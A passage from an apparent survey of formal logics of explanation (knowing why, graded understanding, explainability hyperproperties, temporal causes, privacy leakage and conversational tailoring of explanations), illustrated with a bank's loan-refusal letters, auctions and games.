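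In ordinary epistemic logic, any formula with an announcement has an equivalent without one. Pischke uses two small models to prove that this fails for knowing why. In the first, a fact P has one explanation in world 1 and another in world 2, and Q is true only in world 1. The second model adds a world 3, where Q is true and P has a third explanation. The agent cannot tell any of these worlds apart. Announcing Q at world 1 leaves one world in the first model, so the agent then knows why P. In the second model it leaves two worlds with different explanations, so the agent still does not know why P. Yet no formula without announcements distinguishes the two situations beforehand. An auditor could therefore have a complete list of what a recipient knows and knows why, written in the language without announcements, and still be unable to predict whether a given letter will let the recipient know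 why.

An obvious repair is a conditional operator, Ky_i(Q, F), which requires one explanation of F to hold in all the worlds that i cannot rule out and where Q is true. Ky₁(D, R) is true of the first clerk, who would know why if there were a default. Pischke gives a complete set of axioms for this operator. Oddly, one of them implies that an agent who knows that Q is false knows why F, given Q, whatever F is. A specification that uses the conditional operator should therefore also require that the recipient considers Q possible.

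The conditional operator still cannot replace announcements, because an announcement can change whether the statement being explained is true. Suppose that a clerk has not yet heard about the refusal, and that the model lists the letter as the explanation of "the clerk knows that the bank refused". That statement is false, so imposing factivity would remove the entry. Once the bank announces the refusal, the statement becomes true, and the clerk knows why it is true only if the entry is still there. Factivity can therefore change whether a formula with announcements is true, though it never affects formulas with the conditional operator. This means that the conditional operator cannot express everything that announcements can.

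These announcements all state facts, but a letter usually also gives a reason, such as "because of the default". One could model this by keeping only the worlds in which [a·d] explains the refusal. The recipient would then know why, whichever column applied. But the language has no formula for "[a·d] explains R", and Pischke leaves the announcement of reasons to future work.

### Being able to say why the explanation explains

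If an applicant hears "because of the default" and believes it, she knows why in the sense of Ky_i, even if she has no idea what a default has to do with getting a loan. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a similar case in which a child hears that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child can repeat the explanation to friends but can't say why faulty wiring would start a fire. Many philosophers would say that the child knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

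Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Explanation*, restates the first logic to take up this distinction. Its operator Uy requires two explanations, t₁ and t₂. In every world that the agent cannot rule out, F must be true and t₂ must explain why t₁ explains F:

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : F))

If t₁ is the default, t₂ could be the policy clause that makes defaults a ground for refusal, or the bank's evidence that people with defaults often fail to repay. The clause would let the applicant check whether the bank followed its policy, while the evidence would let her argue that the policy makes little sense in her case. Both satisfy the formula, so a specification would have to state which kind of second explanation is required.

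Wei then extends the logic to chains of any length. One level counts as minimal understanding, which is the same as knowing why. Two levels count as everyday understanding and three or more as demanding understanding. Ideal understanding requires a chain that ends in a self-evident explanation, which nothing can deepen. One explanation is deeper than another of the same fact if it has more levels.

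The number of levels is a poor measure of what someone has grasped, because it depends on how the modeller divides up the content. The term [a·d] combines the policy clause and the default into a single explanation, giving one level. If the default is the first explanation and the clause is the second, the same information gives two levels. A bank could raise its customers' recorded understanding by splitting its explanations in this way.

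### Levels and comparisons

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, replaces the chains with grades. Each explanation has a whole number as its grade, and the formula U_i^n F means that i meets the nth standard for understanding why F. It is true if F holds in every world that i cannot rule out and a single explanation of grade n or higher explains F for i in all of them. U_i^1 corresponds to Ky_i, and U_i^ω, ideal understanding, requires every finite level. The function E now differs between agents, so an explanation can be available to an analyst but not to an applicant. The grades obey these rules:

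| Explanation | Grade |
|---|---|
| t·s | at least the lower of the two grades |
| t+s | 0 if either grade is 0, otherwise below the lower of the two |
| !t | 0 if t has grade 0, otherwise 2 |
| c, the self-evident explanation | 1 |

If i has minimal understanding of why it knows something, reflecting on that reason with the operation ! takes it to level 2, but no further.

The sum returns, but with a lower grade than either of its parts, because it does not show which explanation applies. If [a·d] and [b·n] both have grade 1, their sum has grade 0 and supports no claim to understanding. But if both have grade 2 and are available to the first clerk wherever they apply, the rules allow their sum to have grade 1. The sum covers all five worlds, so U₁^1 R is true and the first clerk counts as knowing why. Better explanations of the two grounds would thus make the clerk count as knowing why without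 knowing which ground applied. A specification can avoid this by giving every sum grade 0, which the rules permit. It should also set the grade of t·s to the lower of the grades of t and s, because the current rule lets a combination have a higher grade than either of its parts.

The system can also compare agents with the formula (i ≻ j)F, "i understands why F better than j", which is true if j knows F and i reaches a higher level for F than j does. Suppose an applicant who has heard only "because of the default" is at level 1, a clerk who knows the policy is at level 2, and an analyst who knows the evidence behind it is at level 3. Then the analyst understands the refusal better than the clerk, and the clerk better than the applicant. The explanations need not be related, so someone with a grade 3 explanation based on income counts as understanding better than someone with a grade 2 explanation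 based on the default.

A regulator might require that a bank b never understand a refusal R better than its auditor u, written ¬(b ≻ u)R. This formula is true whenever u does not know R, so the bank could comply by not telling the auditor about the refusal. The regulator would also need to require K_u R, which states that the auditor knows about the refusal.

If a specification sets a highest level κ, the comparison adds no expressive power, because it is equivalent to saying that j knows F and that i reaches some level up to κ that j does not. Wei proves that a program can then decide whether any given formula is valid, provided Λ is simple enough for the program to work out which explanations Λ generates. The proof describes a search through a finite number of candidate structures, which shows that such a program exists but not that it would be fast.

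Without a highest level of understanding, no proof system with only finite proofs can be both sound and strongly complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from any set of premises, even an infinite one. For example, the premises (i ≻ j)F, U_j^1 F, U_j^2 F, U_j^3 F and so on contradict one another, because i cannot understand F better than j if j has reached every level. But any finite selection of these premises is consistent, since i could be one level above the highest that it mentions for j. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so it can never derive the contradiction. Wei's system for the full language therefore includes a rule with infinitely many premises. A bank could avoid such a rule by setting a highest level, since three or four levels would be plenty for a loan.

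### Where the explanations come from

None of these logics tests whether something is an explanation. If the modeller adds "the applicant did not meet our lending criteria" to the stock and lets it explain R in every refusal world, the first clerk knows why the bank refused without needing a sum.

The definitions in the two previous sections can fill this gap. If a set of facts explains the refusal exactly when it is a sufficient reason, the result is the table of the three clerks and the "either ground explains" column. If the modeller uses actual causes and includes the order of the checks, those causes are the grounds in the other two columns. The logic of knowing why adds a requirement that neither definition contains: the same explanation must hold in every situation the recipient cannot rule out. A program can check this requirement for each file that leads to a refusal before the bank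 sends any letters.

Nothing comparable exists for the grades. Wei mentions specificity, integration with other knowledge and robustness under changed circumstances as possible standards, and leaves the choice to whoever applies the logic. A regulator who wants applicants to reach level 2 would have to define that level in other terms, such as being able to identify the policy clause the bank applied.

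## Requiring explanations from a whole multi-agent system

A regulator may want a guarantee that the bank will explain every refusal it could issue well, including those that depend on other people, such as a guarantor who withdraws. One good letter to one applicant does not provide that guarantee. The requirement then applies to the whole system, and the checker has to consider all the ways the system could behave.

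In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) express explainability requirements as logical formulas. They treat explainability as an intended flow of information, so whenever a certain outcome occurs, the agent concerned must have observed enough to know why.

### Knowledge over time

Temporal logic describes a system by its runs. A run is an infinite sequence of time points, each with a list of the facts that are true at it. The main operators are:

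- ○F: F is true at the next time point.
- ●F: there was a previous time point, and F was true then.
- □F: F is true now and at every later time point. (Earlier sections used □ for provability.)
- F U H: H is true now or later, and F is true until then.

To add knowledge, the modeller declares which facts each agent can observe. Agent i knows F (written K_i F) at a time point if F is true at the same time point in every run in which the agent has observed the same things so far. Under this definition, agents forget nothing and always know how much time has passed. An applicant who saw a default in the register in March still knows in May that it was there, even if it was deleted in April.

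Whether an agent knows something therefore depends on runs that never happened. Computer scientists use the term hyperproperty for a property that relates several runs. An auditor with a complete log of what a bank did last year cannot tell from the log alone whether applicants were able to know why the bank refused them. The auditor also needs a model of what else could have happened.

### What would have led to an offer

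Finkbeiner and Siber's main example is a simplified hiring system with two agents. In each round, Recruiter picks a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. At the same time, Applicant, who stands for a stream of different people, applies with a job and a gender. Applicant gets an offer if both match. After the decision, Applicant sees Recruiter's preferences in the explainable version but only the outcome in the unexplainable one. Applicant cannot force an offer in either version, so the versions differ only in what a rejected person can learn.

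The requirement is

□(¬offer → ⋁ K_i((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer)).

The sign ⋁ joins formulas with "or", one for each pair of Applicant's attributes α and β. The counterfactual (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer means that if Applicant had applied with α and β, there might have been an offer. More exactly, at least one of the closest runs in which Applicant has α and β contains an offer at that point. One run is at least as close to the actual run as another if the other shares all its differences from the actual run. The whole formula means that after every rejection, there is a pair of attributes that Applicant knows might have led to an offer.

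Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when Recruiter wanted a woman for sales, so applying for sales would have got her an offer. If she sees only the rejection, she cannot rule out that Recruiter wanted a woman for accounting, in which case applying for sales would have failed too. She cannot be sure of any other pair of attributes either, so the unexplainable system violates the requirement. If she sees Recruiter's preference, she knows that "sales, female" was the right pair.

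Even in the unexplainable version, Applicant knows that some other application would have succeeded, without knowing which one. Finkbeiner and Siber call this weak explainability, and it differs from the main requirement as K∃ differs from ∃K in the logic of knowing why. Their formula for it is flawed because it puts the "or" inside the "if" part of the counterfactual, which then requires only that Applicant have some pair of attributes. The actual application already meets that condition, so the closest run is the actual one, and the formula is false after every rejection. Placing the "or" between the knowledge operator and the counterfactuals gives the intended meaning: K_i ⋁((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer).

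The requirement also depends on whose choices may change. If Recruiter wants an accountant and Applicant cannot qualify as one, nothing Applicant does will help, so the requirement fails even though Applicant can see the reason. A more general version also allows changes to Recruiter's preferences, so "if Recruiter had wanted someone for sales" counts as an explanation.

Each agent can have its own notion of which runs are similar. Applicant's notion might exclude runs where Applicant has a different gender, since nobody can act on advice to change it. The explainable system then violates the requirement, because Recruiter rejects some people only for their gender. An auditor looking for discrimination needs gender to vary, so a specification should give the applicant and the auditor different similarity relations.

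### A variable for the cause

Listing every pair of attributes in advance is feasible for a short form but not for behaviour over time, where an agent can act at any of many points. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, replace the list with a variable, X. They call their logic YLTL², in which Y stands for "why", LTL for linear-time temporal logic and the 2 for second-order, because X ranges over sets of runs. A typical requirement is

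□(ψ → ∃X. K_i(X ⤳_A ψ)).

From left to right, the symbols mean:

- □: at every time point,
- ψ →: if the effect ψ occurs,
- ∃X: there is a set of runs X
- K_i: such that, in every run that agent i cannot tell apart from the actual one,
- X ⤳_A ψ: X is the cause of ψ among the actions in the set A.

A system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. As with Ky_i, ∃X comes before the knowledge operator, so the cause has to be the same in all the runs that i considers possible.

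The cause here is a temporal cause, which differs from the actual causes of Section 5. It is a set of runs that can differ from the actual run only in the actions in A. A run ρ belongs to the set if the effect ψ still occurs whichever of ρ's changes are made, from none to all of them, while every action outside A stays as it was. The cause contains every such run, so there is exactly one cause for each effect, time point and choice of A.

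In the loan case, we can treat the default, income and guarantor as the actions. Our applicant would still be refused if the default remained, whatever the income and guarantor, or if the default were cleared and the other two facts stayed the same. The cause of the refusal is therefore the set of files in which D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G) is true, a formula that includes both grounds. The cause would have been D if the applicant had earned enough, and ¬I ∧ ¬G if there had been no default.

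Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish three versions of the requirement by whether the set A contains only the agent's own actions (internal), only everyone else's (external), or all actions (full). They prove that a system that satisfies the full version also satisfies the other two.

Suppose the applicant knows the lending rule, her low income and her lack of a guarantor, but not what is in the credit register. Income and guarantor count as her own actions, and the default counts as someone else's. If the bank tells her only that it refused the loan, two files remain possible:

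| Version | Cause if there is a default | Cause if there is none | Does she know the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal (I and G may change) | any file | ¬I ∧ ¬G | no |
| external (D may change) | any file | any file | yes |
| full (all three may change) | D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G) | ¬I ∧ ¬G | no |

"Any file" means that no change to those facts would have altered the outcome. She knows the external cause because a different entry in the register could not alone have got her the loan. Applicants with enough income or a guarantor can work out there must be a default. A bank that sends bare refusals therefore satisfies only the external version. If every refusal letter also states whether there is a default on file, the bank satisfies all three.

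The full version requires more than the logic of knowing why. In Section 7, a clerk who learned only that there was a default knew why the bank refused. That clerk does not know the full temporal cause, because it is D for some of the remaining files and D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G) for another.

### An auction with secret bids

In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone bids, and the first bidder wins. In the model by Finkbeiner and colleagues, others can go on bidding for a while without knowing they are too late. In one run, Bidder 2 bids at time 2, Bidders 2 and 3 bid at time 3, and Bidder 1 bids at time 4. At time 5, the auction is closed and Bidder 2 has won.

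Let o mean "the auction is open", b₁ "Bidder 1 bids" and w₁ "Bidder 1 wins". The internal requirement for Bidder 1 is

□((¬w₁ ∧ ¬o ∧ ●o) → ∃X. K₁(X ⤳_{b₁} ¬w₁)).

The part before the arrow is true only when the auction has just closed without Bidder 1 winning. Bidder 1 must then know which of its own bids, made or not made, led to the loss. The privacy requirement, □¬K₁ b₂, is that Bidder 1 must never know that Bidder 2 is bidding.

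The auction has three variants. In the blind one, Bidder 1 cannot see the other bids, so it doesn't know how early it should have bid. In the public one, it can see all the bids. In the explained one, everyone receives a signal when the first bid arrives, but it does not identify the bidder. In the run above, Bidder 1 learns from the signal at time 2 that it lost because it had not bid by then.

The blind auction is private but not explainable. The verdicts for the other two, with the checking time in seconds, were:

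| Auction | Bidders | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| public | 2 | holds, 0.78 | holds, 0.87 | holds, 0.81 | fails, 0.30 |
| public | 3 | holds, 1.47 | holds, 1.80 | holds, 1.63 | fails, 0.30 |
| public | 4 | holds, 3.19 | holds, 3.73 | holds, 3.48 | fails, 0.50 |
| public | 5 | holds, 7.24 | holds, 9.52 | holds, 10.3 | fails, 1.21 |
| explained | 2 | holds, 0.86 | fails, 1.02 | fails, 1.02 | fails, 0.24 |
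| explained | 3 | holds, 1.39 | fails, 1.89 | fails, 1.82 | holds, 0.25 |
| explained | 4 | holds, 3.40 | fails, 3.82 | fails, 4.03 | holds, 0.29 |
| explained | 5 | holds, 8.03 | fails, 9.92 | fails, 10.4 | holds, 0.29 |

The explained auction fails the external version because its signal covers only the first bid. In the example run, the external cause involves Bidder 2's bids at times 2 and 3 and Bidder 3's bid at time 3, because any one of them would have beaten Bidder 1's bid at time 4. Bidder 1 cannot work out who made these bids. Even with a single rival, Bidder 1 could not tell whether the rival bid a second time.

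With only two bidders, the signal reveals a private bid. If Bidder 1 has not bid, they can infer from the signal that Bidder 2 has. A bank could make the same mistake with joint loans. If its letter tells two applicants that one of them has a default, an applicant with a clean record learns that it is the other. With three applicants, that person could not tell which of the other two has the default.

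The privacy formula □¬K₁ b₂ is weaker than the requirement Finkbeiner and colleagues introduce it as, which is that Bidder 1 never knows *whether* Bidder 2 bids. It only rules out Bidder 1 knowing that Bidder 2 does bid. While the auction is open and no signal has arrived, Bidder 1 knows that nobody, including Bidder 2, has bid. The explained auction would therefore fail the stricter requirement □(¬K₁ b₂ ∧ ¬K₁ ¬b₂), however many people took part.

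If several bidders are first at the same moment, the model does not determine which of them wins. When Bidder 1 loses a tie, the definition returns an empty cause, because the same bids could have won. Finkbeiner and colleagues interpret this as Bidder 1 having already acted optimally and lost by chance. But a losing bidder might want to know that an earlier bid would have won outright, unless the auction had only just opened.

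### When an explanation must reveal a secret

Rock paper scissors shows how explanation and privacy can conflict. Each player sees only their own move and the outcome. This satisfies all three versions of the explanation requirement for a losing player, because a player who loses with rock knows the opponent played paper. But because players can infer the opponent's move in this way, the game violates a privacy requirement that Player 1 must not know the opponent played rock unless the game is a draw.

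A popular variant adds a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Someone who loses with rock now cannot tell whether the opponent played paper or the well, so they don't know whether scissors or paper would have won. The internal and full versions therefore fail. The external version still holds because the loser knows which of the opponent's moves would have lost to their own. The privacy requirement now holds too. Each check on either game took about a second or less.

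In Finkbeiner and colleagues' matching pennies game, each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and everyone wins if all the coins match. Players see only their own coin and the outcome. With two players, this setup satisfies all three versions. With more, a loser cannot tell whether a different choice would have helped. Sending a player a private signal when theirs was the only coin that did not match solves this for the internal version.

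But the signal violates the requirement that a losing Player 1 must not know Player 2's coin. The game meets that requirement only without the signal and with more than two players. No other signal could avoid the problem, because if Player 1 knows that switching coins would have won the game, Player 1 can deduce that all the other coins showed the opposite side. In the auction, by contrast, the designers could satisfy both requirements once there were at least three bidders. A regulator who wants both explanations and privacy should therefore check that some design can provide both before requiring them.

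These privacy requirements concern only what an agent can know for certain. With three bidders, Bidder 1 might be 99% sure that the first bid came from the richer of its two rivals, and the formula □¬K₁ b₂ would still be true.

Explanations of trained models usually leak information in this less certain way. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether a person's record was in its training data. For a lender, this could reveal its past customers. Explanations can make the guess more accurate. They can also expose sensitive features of the input or help someone copy the model, according to *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026). *Explanations Leak* (2026) singles out counterfactual explanations because they show which features a model relies on and where its decisions change. The Court of Justice suggested much the same kind of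 explanation for credit profiling.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage for 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. With default settings, the methods leaked up to 74.9% more information about membership than earlier work had reported. Adding noise to the explanations, limiting extreme values and masking parts of them reduced the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and reduced the explanations' usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. This is encouraging, but unlike the auction result, it does not prove that a secret is safe. A stronger attack could recover more, and loan records may behave differently from images.

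### What the checker needs

To verify such a requirement, someone has to supply three things:

- a model of the system with a finite number of states, which contains every run that could occur;
- a list of each agent's actions and of the facts it can observe;
- a fixed rule for which runs are more similar to the actual one, such as the comparison of changes described above.

A program called a model checker can then decide whether the requirement holds. This works for Finkbeiner and Siber's logic because it can be translated into a first-order logic of runs and time points that already has such a procedure. The variable X makes the problem harder, since no algorithm can check formulas that quantify freely over sets of runs. YLTL² avoids this because each temporal cause is unique, so the checker only has to test whether the cause is the same in all the runs that the agent cannot tell apart,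 without searching for X.

A correction to the YLTL² paper limits the method further. The paper originally claimed that its procedure was correct for every formula of the logic, but the procedure can give wrong answers when "or" connects two claims about the same cause X. It can then accept a system in which some runs fit one claim and some fit the other, though no single X fits them all. The corrected procedure excludes such formulas. It also requires the effect to be an ordinary temporal fact, so one cannot use it to ask why an agent knows something. All the requirements in the paper meet these restrictions.

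In the worst case, the memory needed grows as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), which gets taller as formulas nest more knowledge operators and causes. Checking formulas about knowledge and time, without causes, is already about this hard. The internal, external and full requirements have little nesting, so the memory needed grows exponentially only with the length of the formula for the effect, and polynomially with the size of the system.

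The size of the system grows exponentially with the number of agents. The largest model in the experiments was a 12-player game of matching pennies with 4,096 transitions between states. A loan form with twelve yes-or-no questions has 4,096 possible sets of answers, and one with twenty has more than a million. The method is therefore practical for a small written policy or a protocol for exchanging messages between several agents. For an agent built on a large language model, the method would need a much simpler model of the agent, and the verdict would apply to the real agent only as far as that model was accurate.

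### Information that the recipient never puts together

The agents in these models are logically omniscient, as in ordinary epistemic logic, but real recipients are not. An applicant with enough income who receives a bare refusal counts as knowing the full cause, because a default is the only ground left. In practice, she may not know the lending rule, or may never think to rule out the alternatives. Adding runs with other rules accounts for her not knowing the rule, but the logic cannot represent a failure to draw the conclusion.

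Both papers acknowledge this limit. Finkbeiner and Siber leave aside how to present explanations and which ones matter to a human user. Finkbeiner and colleagues say that their requirements capture explainability in a "qualitative information-theoretic sense" and treat users' preferences as a separate problem. A system that passes the check has given the recipient enough information to identify the cause. A failure is more conclusive, because it means that in at least one possible run, even a perfect reasoner could not have identified the cause from the declared observations.

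The list of observations partly determines how much a specification leaves the recipient to work out. If the list contains only what the letter states, and leaves out what the applicant knows about her own finances, a bare refusal no longer passes and the bank has to put the missing facts in the letter. For privacy, a longer list is safer, because a short one makes secrets look better protected than they are. A regulator who wants to check both could model the applicant as two agents, one who has only read the letter and one who knows everything she might plausibly have found out.

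## Fitting the explanation to the person who asked

Suppose the bank writes to our applicant that it refused her loan because her income is too low and she has no guarantor. Both facts are true, together they are a sufficient reason, and if the program checks income first, they are the ground on which it stopped. But she has never heard that a guarantor can make up for a low income, so she cannot see why lacking one led to the refusal. The basic logic of knowing why would still count her as knowing why, provided she believes the letter. The graded versions could place her at a low level, but they would not show the bank what she is missing.

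### Finding the gap in her reasoning

Luo, Studer and Dastani, in *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, use justification terms to locate what the person asking is missing. They drop the application law, because someone can have a reason for "if F then H" and a reason for F without having combined them into a reason for H. They also use variables in a new way, to mark something for which the agent has no reason yet. Logicians call a term without variables "ground".

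An explanation in this model is a tree of formulas. It starts from hypotheses, and each further formula follows from the ones before it. The recipient works through the tree with her own reasons and builds a derived term:

- For a hypothesis F, she puts in her reason for F, or a variable if she has none.
- For a step from some premises to H, she applies her reason for the conditional "if these premises, then H" to the terms for the premises. If she has no reason for the conditional, a single variable replaces the whole term for H.

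She understands the explanation if and only if the derived term for its conclusion is ground, meaning that she has a reason for every hypothesis and every step.

The bank's explanation starts from ¬I and ¬G, joins them into ¬I ∧ ¬G and concludes R. In Section 2, the payslips p and the blank guarantor field g gave the term n for ¬I ∧ ¬G, and b was the policy clause on income and guarantors. Three applicants could then have these derived terms:

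| The applicant | Derived term for R | Understands |
|---|---|---|
| knows both facts and the clause | [b·n] | yes |
| knows the clause, but thinks that her brother signed as guarantor | [b·[[c·p]·x]] | no |
| knows both facts, but not the clause | y | no |

The refusal letter gives all three a good reason to believe R, but it does not count because the derived term may use only their reasons for the parts of this explanation. But "we sent you a refusal letter, so we refused the loan" is also a tree, and every applicant would understand it. The definition tests only whether someone can follow an explanation, so a specification still needs the earlier conditions on what explains a refusal.

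### A conversation about guarantors

The bank cannot see the applicant's derived term, so it has to ask. Her feedback marks each formula in the tree with a 1 or a 0. A hypothesis gets a 1 if she has a reason for it, and a later formula gets a 1 if she understands the part of the tree that leads to it. Our applicant, the third in the table, would respond as follows:

1. The bank announces ¬I and ¬G, therefore ¬I ∧ ¬G, therefore R.
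2. She marks ¬I, ¬G and ¬I ∧ ¬G with 1, and R with 0. Since she accepts the premise of the last step, the bank can tell that she lacks the step itself.
3. The bank looks for a way to fill in that step, or for a new explanation of R. It prefers the explanation with the fewest parts that it is unsure she can justify and, if there is a tie, the one with the fewest steps.
4. It replies that with a low income and no guarantor, nobody who can afford the repayments has promised to make them (call this N), and that a bank does not lend in that situation.
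5. She knows what a guarantor is, which gives her a reason s for the step to N, and she knows enough about lending to have a reason r for the step from N to R. Her derived term is now [r·[s·n]], which has no variables. She marks everything with 1 and the conversation ends.

If she had also marked ¬G with 0, the bank could have learned nothing about the steps from the later zeros, since that one missing fact could have caused them all.

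Luo and colleagues prove that the exchange can end with the person who asked having a ground term for the claim whenever the explainer has some explanation that she understands. The proof assumes that each agent has only finitely many explanations and that her feedback is truthful. The earliest 0 in her feedback on a failed explanation identifies a fact or step that she lacks. The explainer can then discard every explanation that uses it, without ever discarding the one she would understand. In an earlier version of the model, based on beliefs, the explainer received this information about her directly and did not have to infer it (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023, *Providing personalized Explanations*).

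In this model, hearing a hypothesis never gives the recipient a reason for it, which has odd consequences for a bank. If the letter mentions a default that she knew nothing about, her term for D stays a variable, however often the bank repeats the claim. Under the public announcements of Section 7, she would have believed it. People's actual responses fall somewhere between these two, and the practical remedy is to enclose an extract from the credit register, which she can accept as a source.

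The preference for few uncertain parts is riskier. The explanation above has four parts that the bank might be unsure about (two facts and two steps), while "You have a default, so we refused" has only two. A bank that knew nothing about the applicant would therefore start with the default, even if its program had stopped at the income check. I expect any rule that rewards ease of understanding to have this problem, so a specification should first restrict the bank to the ground its program used and only then let it choose the easiest wording.

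Understanding an explanation is also different from accepting it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a driver who tells a policeman that he was speeding to get to a party. The policeman understands the explanation but does not accept it. Luo and colleagues leave acceptance to future work.

### Correcting her picture of the bank

The person asking may have false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge. Research on automated planning, in which programs work out sequences of actions to reach a goal, addresses this with a method called model reconciliation. The program and the person have different models of the task, and an explanation changes the person's model until the program's plan makes sense in it.

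Vasileiou (2025), in *Explainable Decision-Making*, a dissertation supervised by William Yeoh, states the idea in ordinary logic. Let A be the agent's set of formulas, H the human's, and F a formula that follows from A but not from H. An explanation is a pair (E⁺, E⁻), where E⁺ contains formulas from A to add and E⁻ contains formulas from H to remove, such that F follows from

(H ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻.

The result should also be consistent. The usual preference is for the shortest explanation, counting additions and removals together.

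Suppose the applicant's model contains four formulas: ¬I, ¬G, ¬D (she believes that she has no default) and ¬D → ¬R (she believes that the bank refuses only people with defaults). The bank's model contains D, ¬I, ¬G and the two policy clauses. Her model needs at least two changes to predict the refusal and remain consistent. One is to add the clause (¬I ∧ ¬G) → R, and the other is to remove either ¬D → ¬R or ¬D. Telling her about the default and the clause on defaults takes three changes, so the shortest explanations leave them out.

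Suppose the bank adds the clause and removes ¬D → ¬R. She can now predict the refusal, but she still believes that she has no default. She finds a guarantor, applies again and is refused again. Vasileiou notes that reconciliation can leave such disagreements in place, because it corrects only what the human needs to derive F. The smallest correction may be enough for someone who asked only about the first refusal, but someone who wants a loan also needs her belief about the default corrected.

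Vasileiou also adapts explanations to the words a person knows. An operation called forgetting removes a symbol from a set of formulas while keeping what they imply about the remaining symbols. If the bank's rules are D → S and S → R, where S is a low internal score, forgetting S leaves D → R. The applicant then gets an explanation that avoids the bank's jargon and can no longer cite the low score.

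### What she will do with the answer

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make the listener's purposes part of the definition of a good explanation. "Because" still has to report a cause, in a permissive sense that counts each sufficient ground even when another is present. Which cause the speaker should mention depends on what the listener already believes and has to decide. The account has three stages:

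1. A literal listener rules out every situation in which the statement is false and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities.
2. A speaker chooses the statement that would lead this listener to the most rewarding action, minus the cost of producing and processing the statement.
3. A pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose this statement, and gives more weight to situations in which a helpful speaker would have chosen it.

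The goodness of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus the expected reward without it, both measured in the actual situation.

Take an applicant who knows the lending rule, her low income and her lack of a guarantor, and thinks it equally likely that she does or does not have a default. She can look only for a guarantor, or she can also spend time on clearing a default. Suppose the rewards are:

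| | There is a default | There is no default |
|---|---|---|
| find a guarantor | −1 | 1 |
| find a guarantor and work on clearing a default | 1 | −1 |

There is in fact a default. With no explanation she can only guess, so her expected reward is 0. If the bank says "because of the default", she does both and gets 1, so the explanation has goodness 1. The bank could also truthfully say "because of your low income and missing guarantor". A literal listener would learn nothing from this, but a pragmatic listener would reason that a helpful bank would have mentioned any default, conclude that there is none, and get −1. For a pragmatic listener, this true explanation therefore has goodness −1, which is worse than no explanation.

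This calculation assumes the bank is cooperative, as Harding and colleagues do in their examples, but a bank that wants to avoid complaints may not be. A specification can prevent this problem by requiring the bank to state in every letter whether other grounds also apply.

The account differs from Halpern and Pearl's definition on two conditions from Section 5. The first is that a nontrivial explanation must contain something the recipient does not already know. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late, knows that Charlie is cross about it, and wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. "Because you were late" tells Bob nothing new if he takes it literally, but it helps him because he can infer that the birthday was not a problem. The second condition is minimality. If two roommates each drank Bob's milk and he wants to talk to whoever did it, naming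 both is better than naming one. Shorter explanations are still often better, but in this account the reason is that extra words take effort.

All this requires someone to supply the rewards. When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants, Harding and colleagues substitute a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores if the outcome changes, with the score averaged over the circumstances that could arise. They show that this game reproduces a pattern from earlier experiments, in which people tend to mention the unusual cause when an outcome needs two causes and the usual one when either would be enough. The purposes of a loan letter are easier to identify, since most recipients want to contest the decision or apply again. A specification could list those two purposes and require the letter to serve both.

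### Tests of corrections and conversations

Vasileiou tested several of these ideas on people recruited online:

| Task | People analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correct a faulty delivery plan | 72 | 91% succeeded with an explanation, 24% without |
| rate explanations that use only familiar terms | 120 | higher ratings than for generic explanations, though less clearly as the number of familiar terms grew |
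| find out why a robot is offline | 97 | 2.60 of 4 questions right after a dialogue, 0.30 after a single explanation |
| explain a contradiction | 62 | 83% of classified answers implied more than a minimal change of belief |
| revise beliefs after an explanation | 60 | 92% of classified answers made more than a minimal change |

In the delivery task, participants read that a truck used one gallon of fuel per mile, then planned its route. The truck really used two, so it would stall on the direct route. One group received the correct figure, in text and in an animation, while the other learned only which actions were wrong. In the first group, 32 of 35 participants then repaired their plans, compared with 9 of 37 in the second. The first group also answered an average of 6 out of 8 comprehension questions correctly. This is good evidence that a correction helps, but it doesn't show that the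 smallest correction is best, because nobody received a longer one. The researchers wrote the text by hand, so the study did not test automatic translation from formulas.

In the vocabulary test, six groups of 20 people read explanations of a robot's behaviour in which Greek letters replaced some of the terms. They knew the meaning of one, two or three of these letters. Those who got explanations in familiar terms gave significantly higher ratings on all seven questions when they knew one or two letters, but on only three questions when they knew three. So removing unfamiliar terms helped, at least when there were many of them. But this was a weak comparison, because the alternative contained symbols that meant nothing to the reader. The ratings also measure only how well people felt they understood, so they don't show whether an applicant would understand an explanation correctly.

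The robot test measured understanding with questions that had right answers. People given a single explanation, fitted to what the robot assumed they already knew, could answer almost none of them, while those who could ask questions of their own did far better. In this dialogue group, the 11 people who stopped after one question averaged 1.18 out of 4, and the 37 who asked more averaged 3.02. People chose how long to continue, so those who asked more may have been better at the task anyway. The dialogue also gave people more information than the single explanation did, and the experiment cannot separate that from the benefit of being able to ask, so a bank might get much of the same improvement from a longer letter.

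The last two experiments concern how people change their minds. Participants read, for example, that worried people find it hard to concentrate, that Alice was worried, and that Alice concentrated easily. The smallest change that resolves the contradiction is to deny that Alice was worried. Most people instead qualified the general rule, perhaps by suggesting that some people cope well with worry. Vasileiou counts this as a larger change, because giving up the rule also removes its predictions about everyone else. Likewise, someone who thinks a bank lends to anyone with enough income, and then hears that it refused a well-paid applicant, will probably think of an exception before doubting that the applicant is well paid.

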